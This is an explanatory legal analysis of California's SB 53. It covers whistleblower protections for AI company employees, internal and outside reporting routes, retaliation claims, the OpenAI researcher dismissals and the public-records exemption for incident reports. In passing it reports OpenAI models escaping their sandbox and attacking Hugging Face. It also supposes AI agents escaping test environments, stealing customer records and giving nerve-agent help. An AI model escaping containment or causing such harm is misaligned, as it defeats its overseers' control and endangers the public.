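During the initial review of a hotline call, the Attorney General or the agency that receives the referral must keep the information confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer. LawAI's criticism that the outside channels have no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality therefore overstates the problem for hotline calls. However, the confidentiality provision does not specify what happens after the initial review, and it refers to calls, so an employee who plans to report by letter or email should ask about confidentiality first.

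The Attorney General may also be unable to do much about a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 lets the office sue large developers over certain violations, but LawAI found no clear mandate for it to intervene when there is no violation.

### Federal authorities, the police and the press

SB 53 does not define "federal authority" or name any agency. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) questions whether the phrase includes members of Congress, and LawAI has the same doubt. Legislators can expressly protect disclosures to Congress, as they did in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law on corporate fraud. A federal agency is the safer recipient, but LawAI observes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so a protected report may reach an office with no power to act.

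Luskin also asked whether "Attorney General" means California's or the United States'. The context suggests California's, since that office runs the hotline mentioned in the same section. This makes little difference to an employee, because the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority.

The SB 53 list omits Cal OES, local police and most state agencies. In an emergency, the developer may have to alert the police within 24 hours, but a covered employee who calls them about the same danger cannot rely on section 1107.1(a). The employee can rely only on section 1102.5, and only if they suspect a violation.

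Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who testifies about a suspected violation before a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry. Neither law expressly protects an employee who goes to a journalist or posts the information online, even when the danger is imminent.

### Reporting inside the company

No provision requires an employee to report to the company before going to the authorities. A covered employee who prefers to start there can tell a manager or another covered employee with authority to deal with the problem. A company lawyer or human resources officer might not be a covered employee, and so might not qualify under the second option. Section 1102.5 does not require the colleague to be a covered employee, so an employee can report a suspected violation to any colleague with authority to investigate or correct it.

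Large frontier developers must also run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must give the person who reported monthly updates on the status of its investigation and any action it has taken. This implies a way to message someone without knowing their name, such as an inbox the person opens with a case number, but SB 53 leaves the design to the developer.

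The developer must share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom a report accuses of wrongdoing. For an employee whose manager has dismissed a concern, the quarterly sharing may be the main reason to use the channel, because the board should eventually see the report.

LawAI doubts that reports will always stay anonymous. SB 53 does not forbid a company from trying to identify who sent a report, and the list of possible senders is short if only a few safety specialists can use the channel. Opening the channel to all employees would make those specialists safer. Section 1102.5 probably protects other employees who report a violation through such a channel, because the people who run it have authority to investigate, but SB 53 does not require the company to give those employees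 access. The law also does not define a "reasonable" process. LawAI warns that employees may hesitate to use a channel run by the company's lawyers, who owe their duty to the company, or by an executive whom a report might accuse.

Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies must run such a process. In January 2026, LawAI identified OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer, but the number has probably grown as new models have been released.

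SB 53 does not require developers to publish details of their internal channels, and little public information about them is available. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report* mentions that Meta and OpenAI had public channels for raising concerns before SB 53 passed, and suggests that companies could easily extend them to the United States. It does not describe how the channels work, so it does not show whether they offer the anonymity, monthly updates and board reports that California now requires. Anthropic told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that SB 53 would formalize practices it already followed, but the examples in its letter were its risk policy and its reports on new models, not an internal channel.

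Employees may not know much more than the public. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, an advocacy group that surveys people who work at AI companies, found that they were consistently unaware of their rights and internal reporting options. One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. The group gave no figures for this finding and the survey was still open, so it suggests a problem but doesn't show how widespread it is. It also predates the notices that SB 53 requires.

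### Five people and their best routes

The table applies these rules to five people who know about a problem at a frontier developer. "Danger" means a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, with no suspected violation of the law.

| Person | Best route | Protection for reporting a danger | Protection for reporting a suspected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator on the developer's staff | Attorney General's hotline, or the internal process | SB 53, if the report goes to a listed recipient | SB 53 and section 1102.5 |
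| Product engineer on the developer's staff | Attorney General's hotline, for a suspected violation | Probably none, unless the job includes incident risk | Section 1102.5 |
| Contractor | Hotline for a violation, incident portal for an incident | None under SB 53 | None for an independent contractor; possibly section 1102.5 for a worker from a staffing agency |
| Former employee | Hotline for a violation, incident portal for an incident | None clearly stated for a report after leaving | Section 1102.5 against a new employer, for a report during the old job; uncertain for a report after leaving |
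| Outside auditor | Hotline for a violation, incident portal for an incident | None under SB 53 | None against the developer; possibly section 1102.5 against the auditor's own employer |

The product engineer has the most to gain from identifying a violation. If she learns that her company, a large frontier developer, released a model without a safety test that its framework promised, section 1102.5 protects her in reporting this to any government agency, including Cal OES. If she knows only that the model seems dangerous, neither section is likely to help, although Luskin notes that California courts also recognize claims over firings that violate public policy.

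Both laws protect employees, and independent contractors are not employees. Some contract workers are instead employed by a staffing agency that sends them to the developer. For the purposes of section 1102.5, the California Labor Code counts certain businesses that use such workers as employers, so the law may bar the developer from retaliating against them for reporting a violation. SB 53 has no similar rule for danger reports. LawAI also thinks that someone who works full-time for one developer on a long contract could ask a court to treat them as an employee.

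If someone reported a violation at one company and then moved to another, the new employer is not allowed to punish them for the earlier report. The law is less clear about whether it protects someone who reports only after leaving. That person can no longer be fired by the developer, but may have signed an agreement that restricts what they can disclose. An employee who suspects a violation and plans to leave may therefore be better protected if they report it before they go.

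An outside auditor who works for an auditing firm is that firm's employee, not the developer's. Section 1102.5 refers to violations of the law in general, not only the employer's, so it may stop the firm from punishing an auditor who reports a developer. However, it does not stop the developer from dropping the firm. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the work continues, according to CalMatters.

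### The dispute over narrow coverage

Luskin argued that every potential whistleblower at an AI company should have a way to report. She objected that the chapter leaves out contractors, consultants, outside auditors and employees whose work does not directly concern incidents. She also considered the danger test arbitrary and hard to prove, and expected companies to exploit its qualifications in court. Her concern about litigation is plausible, since an employee has to decide whether to report long before a judge interprets the test.

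She wrote that employees would have to show that a risk is foreseeable and material, but section 1107.1(a) requires only reasonable cause to believe it. LawAI regards that standard as favorable to whistleblowers. But she and LawAI agree that the threshold of more than 50 casualties will deter people with reasonable concerns. An evaluator may be sure that a model is dangerous but unable to estimate how many people it could hurt.

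The trade groups that opposed the whistleblower chapter complained, by contrast, that the danger test was too loose. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they wanted the law to protect only reports of illegal conduct, because that would give employers and employees a clear line. They argued that people can disagree about whether a research experiment is risky at all. This is a reasonable argument for some limit. But requiring illegality would leave employees with little more protection than section 1102.5 gives them, and neither state law would protect reports of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law.

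One argument for limiting danger reports to people responsible for incident risk is that they have the right expertise. LawAI criticizes the limit but accepts that these people are likely to make better-informed reports. That may justify treating a safety evaluator differently from a product engineer who has heard about a problem secondhand. It does not explain why contractors are excluded, since developers often use them for the tests that reveal dangerous behavior.

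The experts whose 2025 report shaped SB 53 thought that wider coverage might improve accountability, but they were concerned about cost, because developers might need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for contractors and other third parties. The AI Whistleblower Initiative rejected this reasoning in its response to the report. It pointed out that most of the companies concerned already have to follow the European Union's Whistleblowing Directive in Europe, which protects suppliers, shareholders, board members, unpaid advisers and evaluation providers, among others.

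The group added that the directive had not produced an overwhelming number of reports and that companies were satisfied with their wider channels. Its evidence of their satisfaction dates from 2021, before most EU countries had put the directive into national law. The more persuasive point is that a company with a working European channel would not have to build a Californian one from nothing.

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the state report of November 2026, recommends extending the existing protections for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees. A panel of Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich, Jason Goldman and Gillian Hadfield drew up the recommendations. According to CalMatters, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but the pledge it quoted did not mention whistleblowers.

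The change would directly help two of the five people in the table. It might also help an outside auditor, depending on how a bill defined a contractor. The same report suggests that the state might assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire them, and a state-assigned auditor might not be the developer's contractor.

Two other recommendations would reduce the Cal OES problem indirectly. Under the proposed 48-hour deadline, the evaluator who found the falsified logs on 1 June could suspect a violation by 4 June instead of 17 June. If developers had to report more loss-of-control events, more failures to report would be violations, which any employee could report under section 1102.5. Neither change would protect an employee who tells Cal OES about a catastrophic danger while the developer is still complying with the law. To protect that employee, the Legislature would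 have to add Cal OES to the list in section 1107.1(a), which is not among the recommendations CalMatters listed.

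## What an employee can do about retaliation or a silencing contract

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for making a protected report. It also forbids rules, policies and contracts that would prevent such a report. An employee can sue over either violation, with a burden of proof that favors the employee and quick access to a court order. The chapter is much less clear about money and deadlines.

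### Confidentiality and severance agreements

Much of the interest in AI whistleblower laws began with a dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) recounts how news broke in May 2024 that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement terms or lose their vested equity. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing that people who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed, according to the San Francisco Public Press. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms.

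Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to the authorities, according to Engadget's *OpenAI whistleblowers call for SEC probe into NDAs*. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' rights to make protected disclosures. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) says it is not publicly known whether the SEC acted.

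Under SB 53, a developer could not use such a consent rule to stop a covered employee from making a protected report to the Attorney General. The ban covers enforcing a contract as well as entering into one, so it should also help people who signed before 2026. It does not cancel an employee's other confidentiality duties. The table shows how the ban applies to some common clauses.

| Clause | Position under SB 53 |
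|---|---|
| The employee needs the company's consent before giving information to any authority | Unlawful if it prevents a protected report |
| The employee may not criticize the company in public or talk to journalists | Not forbidden, unless it also prevents a protected report |
| The employee must keep information confidential, except where the law protects its disclosure | Not forbidden |
| The employee gives up all existing legal claims in return for severance pay | Not addressed, so signing may end a retaliation claim |
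| The employee must take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court | Not addressed |

Section 1107.1(b), which SB 53 added, forbids a frontier developer to enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5, such as telling Cal OES about a suspected violation. Section 1102.5 itself restricts an employer's rules, regulations and policies but does not mention contracts. Section 1107.1(b) does not use the word "enforce", so it gives less help with older contracts.

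The timing of a severance agreement may also matter, because the ban protects a "covered employee" and SB 53 does not clearly extend it to people who have left. Someone who signs before their last day is still an employee, but the developer could argue that the agreement limits only what they disclose after they leave.

Bullock and Arnold quote a rule in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a proposed federal law, that no contract, policy form or condition of employment may waive or alter the rights the Act creates. SB 53 has no equivalent. They also point out that a broad agreement can deter a whistleblower even if a court would refuse to enforce it, because few people want to risk being sued. An employee offered money to sign should therefore ask for a written exception for protected reports, and ideally see a lawyer first.

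The San Francisco Public Press observed that SB 53 does not mention equity clawbacks of the kind Saunders described. This omission does not make clawbacks lawful, because the chapter does not list any forms of retaliation. Taking back an employee's shares because of a protected report would be retaliation in the ordinary sense. The chapter does mention loss in the value of equity in its definition of property damage, which helps determine whether a risk is catastrophic. The Public Press misread that line as a limit on what a whistleblower could recover.

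### The notice of rights

Developers can meet the statute's requirement for clear notice with either a workplace notice or a yearly written notice, but employers and employees may get conflicting advice about this. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers, presents both as required. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) correctly describes them as alternatives.

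A developer that chooses to post a workplace notice must keep it on display at all times and periodically send an equivalent notice to covered employees who work remotely. Acknowledging the yearly notice does not commit an employee to silence, but the employee should check that the document contains nothing else.

A developer that gives no notice violates section 1107.1, but SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million does not apply to that violation, to retaliation or to silencing contracts. The penalty covers failures to publish documents, report incidents or follow a safety framework, and false statements about risk. Enforcement under this chapter therefore depends largely on employees who are willing to bring a claim.

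### How a retaliation claim works

A retaliation claim has two stages, each with its own standard of proof. Suppose a safety evaluator finds that a model gives expert help with making a nerve agent, and learns that her company will release it unchanged. She calls the Attorney General's hotline on 1 March. On 10 March her director hears about the call and writes to a colleague that she has "gone outside the team". The company fires her on 24 March, saying that she broke company policy in January by sending test results to her private email account.

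She first has to show that SB 53 protected her call. She was responsible for assessing the risk of incidents, she called a listed recipient, and she had reasonable cause to believe that the release posed a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Her test results would be the main evidence for that belief.

**The employee's burden.** She must then show "by a preponderance of the evidence" that the call was a contributing factor in her dismissal. This means that the call more likely than not played a part, even if it wasn't the only or main reason. The director's message shows that he knew about the call and disliked it, and the company fired her two weeks later. A good performance review from February would also help.

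This test refers to an activity "proscribed" by the section, which literally means the retaliation. The intended meaning is fairly clearly the report, because the rest of the sentence refers to activities "protected by this section".

The company must now prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. This standard requires a high probability, so a 60 percent chance would not be enough. If the company says it fired her for breaking the email policy, it must show that it would have done so even if she had never called the hotline.

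The company would probably lose if it had known about the emails in January, done nothing until March, and given two colleagues written warnings for the same conduct. It would have a much better defense if its security team had recommended her dismissal on 26 February, before the call, and the company had fired the last three people who did the same thing. She could then lose even if her director was glad to see her go.

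The case would be harder if she had emailed the test results to herself to give to the Attorney General. Section 1107.1 protects "disclosing" information but does not mention collecting documents. The company would call the copying a separate reason to fire her, and she would argue that it was part of her report. An employee can avoid much of this risk by telling the Attorney General which documents exist and where they are kept, instead of taking copies.

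A claim about a silencing contract should be simpler than a retaliation claim, because the contract is the main evidence and the employee does not have to prove why the company wrote it.

### A court order before the trial

A lawsuit can take years, so SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a superior court for a temporary or preliminary injunction, an order that applies while the case continues. The employee might ask the court to put her back on the payroll, or to stop the company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against her. SB 53 lets the court decide which orders are "just and proper" and does not list specific ones.

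She would need to show "reasonable cause" to believe that a violation has occurred, which is easier than proving the whole case. Under the statute, appropriate relief "shall be issued" once she has shown this, though a judge may still be able to refuse a particular order as inappropriate.

The court must consider both the harm to the dismissed employee and the chilling effect on other covered employees, which is the risk that they will be afraid to use their own rights. If colleagues withdrew safety concerns after her dismissal, their statements would be useful evidence. The chilling effect matters at a developer where only a few people know about a danger, because one dismissal could silence all of them.

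A temporary order normally lasts until a court or agency decides the matter, but the court can set another end date. The developer cannot have the injunction paused while it appeals. Even under an injunction, it can discipline or fire the employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim.

An employee can file the petition in the county where the alleged violation occurred or where "the person resides or transacts business". Luskin reads this as including the county where the employee lives. But in the statute's next sentence, "the person" is the party who must receive notice of the petition, which suggests the phrase means the developer. It is safer to file where the violation occurred or where the developer does business.

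### Money and deadlines

Attorney's fees are the only payment expressly mentioned in section 1107.1. A court may award reasonable fees to an employee who wins, but it does not have to. Luskin criticizes the chapter for not spelling out compensatory damages, punitive damages, back pay or the restoration of benefits. She contrasts it with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which provides for back pay with interest, restored seniority and special damages. The chapter also sets no deadline for a claim.

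Law firms have read the chapter more generously. Greenberg Traurig told employers that covered employees may seek damages for any harm, as well as injunctions and fees. The National Law Review article describes a private right of action, which lets employees sue for themselves. The chapter supports that right by referring to a "civil action brought pursuant to this section" and to a successful plaintiff. But the chapter has no clause on damages, so a developer could dispute whether employees can recover them.

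The main reply to Luskin's criticism is that SB 53 makes its remedies cumulative with those under "all other laws of this state". An employee can therefore combine a claim under section 1107.1 with claims under other laws, the most useful of which is section 1102.5. An employer may owe the employee a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation of section 1102.5, in addition to other remedies. Section 1102.6 sets the same two-stage burden of proof for section 1102.5 claims as SB 53 sets for its own, so an employee can use much of the same evidence for both.

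An employee can also file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Commissioner, the state official who enforces California's employment laws. Section 98.7 of the Labor Code gives the employee one year from the violation to file. If the Commissioner finds retaliation, remedies can include reinstatement and lost wages with interest. The employee does not have to complete this process before suing.

The Legislature seems to have expected complaints to the Labor Commissioner under SB 53's new chapter, although the bill does not name the Commissioner. Its injunction rules refer to administrative proceedings and citations, and they cite section 98.74, which is part of the Commissioner's procedure.

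SB 53 sets no deadline for employees to sue, but California's general time limits still apply. Section 338 of the Code of Civil Procedure allows three years for a lawsuit over a liability created by statute, but the limit for penalties is usually shorter. A developer could dispute which limit applies, so an employee who sues within one year avoids most of the uncertainty.

These other laws help less when an employee has reported a danger but no violation, as the evaluator who called about the nerve agent did. Section 1102.5 does not protect her call, so she cannot use its penalty to make up for what SB 53 lacks. She could have used both laws if she had also told the Attorney General that the release broke the company's published safety framework, and had reasonable cause to believe it. An employee who knows of both a danger and a violation is therefore better protected if the report includes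 both.

She might also claim under California's judge-made law that the firing violated public policy. Luskin thinks this law gives AI employees significant rights but doubts whether SB 53's cumulative remedies include it. Another clause of SB 53 largely resolves that doubt, because it preserves "any rights or remedies under existing law". But such a claim normally follows a dismissal or other discipline, so it may not help someone whom the company has only asked to sign a silencing contract.

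Luskin also notes that SB 53 permits arbitration agreements, which the proposed federal law would void. An employee who has signed one may have to take a damages claim to a private arbitrator. Arbitration is usually less public than a trial, so colleagues might never learn that someone had challenged the company.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In the best-known dispute of this kind since SB 53 took effect, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. They alleged that the company used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information more than once. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not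 terminate employees for raising concerns."

The KJZZ report does not mention a lawsuit or a complaint under section 1107.1, but there may still be one, since an employee may begin with a confidential complaint or private arbitration. The public accounts do show where a claim would be strong or weak.

All three worked on teams concerned with AI safety or with making models follow human intentions. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack, which is good evidence that they were covered employees. It would be harder to show that they had made a protected report. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models. The researchers had also voiced their concerns publicly on X, but neither METR nor the public is among the four recipients in section 1107.1(a).

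According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers said in their letter that they had coordinated and discussed their outside communications with board members and top executives. The law could protect those discussions as reports to superiors if they included a warning about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, and if the executives had authority over the researchers. A discussion about how to work with METR would probably not qualify.

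If one of them showed that a protected report had contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired that person anyway. Korbak said he received no details and nothing in writing. Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once had that access for work and IT had failed to remove it. A court would want to know what the policy was, when the company discovered each breach and how it had treated other people.

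In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the blogger thezvi was skeptical of OpenAI but accepted that it might have legal or ethical reasons not to explain itself publicly. In court, OpenAI would need evidence to meet its burden of proof.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have affected colleagues. The researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", and they asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. SB 53 does not require such a policy, but one would help employees know when they were taking a risk.

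### The state's allegation against OpenAI

When Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the state accused the company of "discouraging employees from speaking up about safety", according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state still has to prove this.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was the predictable result of an internal culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety and accountability. It brings its claims under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not section 1107.1, so a court could decide the case without ruling on whether OpenAI retaliated against a covered employee.

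OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In a longer statement in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Neither published statement directly addresses the allegation about employees, although the October memo had already denied that OpenAI fires people for raising concerns.

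The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the practices the state considers risky. Such an order could make it safer for employees to speak, but would not by itself give a dismissed employee back pay or a job. Anyone who believes OpenAI retaliated against them would still need to bring their own claim, and waiting for the outcome of the state's lawsuit could mean missing the one-year deadline for a Labor Commissioner complaint.

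## Who may see a report, and the exemption from public records requests

Under California's ordinary public records rule, anyone could ask to see an incident report. The Public Records Act, which dates from 1968, creates a presumptive right to see any record that a public agency makes or keeps in connection with its business, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP).

An agency needs an exemption to refuse a request. The First Amendment Coalition's *CRPA Primer* (2023) distinguishes exemptions for particular categories of record from a general "catch-all". An agency can use the catch-all only if the need for confidentiality clearly outweighs the public's right to know, according to the City of Seal Beach's handbook on the law.

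SB 53 spares Cal OES and the Attorney General that weighing. Section 22757.13(f) exempts three kinds of document from the Public Records Act:

- reports of critical safety incidents submitted to Cal OES;
- large developers' reports on their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use;
- covered employees' reports under the Labor Code chapter.

The exemption leaves the public with no right to any part of the incident reports that companies send to Cal OES. It has no end date, so it still applies after a developer has fixed the problem. LawAI was more cautious, writing that the public might not have access to the reports.

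### How far the exemption reaches

The exemption covers reports from the public as well as from companies. It applies to incident reports submitted "pursuant to this section", and that section sets up the portal for "a frontier developer or a member of the public". Shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters described the exemption as covering reports from companies or their employees, but the statute has no such limit. The hospital administrator's report on the medication outage would therefore be exempt.

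It is less clear that the exemption covers the online retailer's report. The exemption refers to "a report of a critical safety incident", and the theft of customer records probably was not one. A requester could argue that a report about a lesser event is an ordinary public record. The state constitution requires courts to read limits on public access narrowly, which helps the requester, but SB 53 says the law should be construed liberally, which helps Cal OES. The same doubt applies to reports about models below the computing threshold, which SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to send.

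Cal OES would probably have a second ground for refusing a public records request. California *Government Code section 7923.600* exempts records of complaints to Cal OES, the Attorney General and the police, and records of their investigations. A retailer's report of a theft by an AI agent is arguably a complaint, but information that a developer volunteers about its own model may not be.

Section 22757.13(f) also does not cover the 24-hour notice of an imminent danger, unless the developer sends it to Cal OES as an incident report. Police could withhold their copy under section 7923.600. A county health department might find it harder to withhold its copy, because for most other agencies that section covers only investigatory or security files compiled for correctional, law enforcement or licensing purposes. The department might have to rely on the catch-all exemption and explain why secrecy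 matters more than access.

### Reports from other employees

SB 53's exemption from public records requests does not mention reports by employees who fall outside its definition of "covered employee". Suppose a product engineer calls the Attorney General's hotline to report that her company skipped a safety test it had promised in its framework. Her report is not a covered employee report, so the Attorney General would have to use one of the general public records exemptions to withhold it.

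The exemption for complaints and investigations in section 7923.600 is the most useful, and it can continue after an investigation ends. The First Amendment Coalition's *accessing consumer complaint records* (2009) cites *Williams v. Superior Court* (1993), in which the California Supreme Court held that police may still keep an investigation file closed at that point. The coalition suggested that a requester might have a better argument if the Attorney General had investigated civil liability instead of a crime, though it was not sure the argument applied. That argument looks weak under the current wording, which exempts the Attorney General's investigations without distinguishing civil from criminal ones.

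A separate rule can protect the engineer's name. The Public Records Act incorporates existing legal privileges, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Summary of the California Public Records Act 2004* (2004). One, section 1041 of the Evidence Code, lets a public agency refuse to identify someone who reported a violation of law in confidence to an authority responsible for that law. The privilege protects only the person's identity. It also requires a suspected violation, so it would not help an engineer who reported only that a model seemed dangerous.

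If the engineer used the incident portal instead, her report on a critical safety incident would be exempt from public records requests whatever her job was. But unless she also suspected a violation, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 would protect her from retaliation.

### What the exemption does not prevent

Anyone who files a report may still publish their own account, because the exemption limits only what the public can demand from an agency. For example, Hugging Face publicly described the intrusion into its systems on 16 July 2026, including more than 17,000 automated actions, before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Filing a report with Cal OES would not have prevented that disclosure. Other duties still apply, such as a hospital's duty to protect its patients' privacy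 or an employee's duties under any confidentiality agreement they have signed.

The exemption also does not, by its terms, block a subpoena or a demand for documents in a lawsuit. It exempts the report from the Public Records Act, and courts have their own rules on evidence. If one of the injured patients sued the hospital, her lawyers could demand the hospital's copy of the report without involving Cal OES. They could also subpoena Cal OES, which might answer that the report is privileged official information. A judge would then decide whether the lawyers could see it and whether they had to keep it confidential. The administrator should therefore write the report assuming that a court may read it.

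Cal OES may also be able to release a report voluntarily, because an exemption from the Public Records Act allows an agency to refuse a request but does not normally forbid disclosure. But Cal OES has promised on its website that people can submit reports confidentially, and releasing one would be hard to reconcile with that promise. For reports about internal use, SB 53 requires Cal OES to limit access to staff with a specific need to know.

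Under the California Legislature's *California § 7921.505*, an agency that gives an exempt record to one member of the public generally loses the right to withhold it from others. This rule applies to a list of exemptions and to "other similar provisions of law". The California Legislature's *AB473* (2021) set out the list, which includes the complaints exemption but not SB 53's. A second requester would therefore have to persuade a court that SB 53's exemption is similar enough.

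### Sharing inside government

The Attorney General and Cal OES may send incident reports and covered employee reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected this to keep decision-makers informed about the technology and its risks. SB 53 does not require either office to share reports, or to tell the developer or the person who filed a report when it shares one.

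Before sending a report, the office must strongly consider trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but it doesn't have to consider the reporter's identity. This matters most for covered employees, because the confidentiality rule for the annual summary doesn't cover the full report, which is more likely to include a name. An employee who reports to the Attorney General can ask the office in writing to remove identifying details before it shares the report, but the office can refuse.

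CalMatters reported that the copies lawmakers receive may have redactions that hide what companies call trade secrets. That is possible, but the agency decides what to redact. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish, such as safety frameworks and transparency reports, but gives them no equivalent right over incident reports sent to the Legislature.

The sharing provision does not mention the developers' regular summaries of risk from internal use. If a summary described a serious danger, Cal OES would have no express authority to send it to the Governor, and the need-to-know rule would make the agency cautious about doing so. Cal OES can, however, share a report of an actual incident during internal use.

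Local agencies, such as city police and county health departments, are also not among the recipients, although they may be the first to deal with an injury. SB 53 does not expressly forbid Cal OES from contacting them or from questioning a developer about a report from the public. To check the hospital administrator's account, an agency would probably have to ask the developer for its records, and the developer could then work out who had complained.

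### What happens to a copy

A copy shared within state government probably remains exempt. Section 22757.13(f) identifies exempt documents by where someone first submitted them or why they made them, not by which agency now holds them. A state department that received the hospital's report from Cal OES could cite the same exemption.

Under section 7921.505, an agency can share a record with another government agency without waiving the record's exemptions if the recipient agrees to keep the material confidential. Only people whom the head of the receiving agency has authorized in writing may then obtain the information. SB 53 does not require Cal OES or the Attorney General to get such an agreement before sharing a report, but getting one would be prudent.

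Copies sent to the Legislature or the federal government are harder to control. The Legislature answers records requests under the Legislative Open Records Act, and federal agencies answer them under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 22757.13(f) mentions neither law. Both have exemptions that might apply, and the federal exemptions cover confidential business information and personal privacy, among other things. But a California statute cannot control how a federal agency responds, and SB 53 does not prohibit a legislator who has read a report from discussing it at a public hearing.

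### The finding that the constitution requires

Article I, section 3 of the California Constitution protects the public's access to government records. When the Legislature limits that access, it must adopt findings that show what interest it is protecting and why that interest needs protection. The Legislature did this for SB 53 in one sentence that covers all three kinds of document. It found that they may include details whose release could endanger the public or make an incident harder to handle.

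California has good reason to withhold some reports, because publishing them could help someone cause another incident. A developer might describe an unrepaired flaw that lets an AI agent escape from a test environment. A report on a nerve agent might reveal which instructions worked.

The finding is a weaker reason to withhold every report in full and permanently. It refers to what a report "may" contain, but the exemption also covers reports that contain nothing dangerous. The date of an incident, the developer's name and the number of people hurt would rarely help an attacker. Once a developer has fixed a flaw and the emergency is over, disclosure can no longer compromise the response, though some technical details may still be dangerous.

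SB 53 uses a narrower method for safety frameworks and transparency reports, which developers must publish but may redact as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Developers must describe the character of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and they must keep the unredacted text for five years. The Legislature could have asked Cal OES to release incident reports with similar redactions after a delay.

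That approach would require Cal OES to have staff who can recognize a dangerous technical detail, and the agency could not undo a mistaken release. A reader might also work out a secret by combining several harmless-looking facts. These are reasons to release reports cautiously, but the Legislature did not explain in its finding why a redacted version would be inadequate.

It also omits one of the better arguments for secrecy, which is that people may report more, and more frankly, if strangers cannot read their reports. For covered employee reports, protecting the employee seems a more natural reason for secrecy than protecting the response to an incident.

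### The dispute over secrecy

The strongest demands for secrecy came from companies. Before the final vote, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet warned that cybercriminals or foreign adversaries might get hold of the risk summaries sent to Cal OES. Without "ironclad safeguards", they wrote, the reporting rules could make people less safe. They mainly worried that Cal OES might fail to protect a valuable collection of documents. An exemption from records requests does not solve that problem, because it does not stop hackers from stealing the documents.

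The groups quoted the 2025 *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in support, but the quoted passage is more balanced than their argument. The policy report advises care with specific details of vulnerabilities, and advance notice to those who could fix them before any wider disclosure. It also says that developers could make general details about risks public without undermining security, especially when other models have already shown the same risks. This advice supports withholding some details temporarily, but not withholding entire reports.

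Anthropic's letter supporting the bill listed the confidential summaries alongside public frameworks and transparency reports. The September amendments had just moved assessments of the risks from using models internally from public disclosure to confidential submission, one of several changes that the committee said addressed opponents' concerns. The public therefore learns about the assessed risks of a large developer's model when the company releases it, but not while the company uses it only internally.

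The argument that confidentiality encourages candour depends on who is reporting. A hospital or a worried engineer can stay silent, so confidentiality may determine whether they report at all. A developer has to report, and a large one faces a penalty if it doesn't. Confidentiality can still affect how much a developer writes, because SB 53 requires only "a short and plain statement", and a company that expects its report to become public has reason to keep it short.

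*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement must therefore depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. If journalists cannot read incident reports, they cannot compare them with the company's public statements or victims' experiences.

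At the Assembly hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Legislators can receive copies of reports if Cal OES chooses to send them, but members of the public cannot get them this way.

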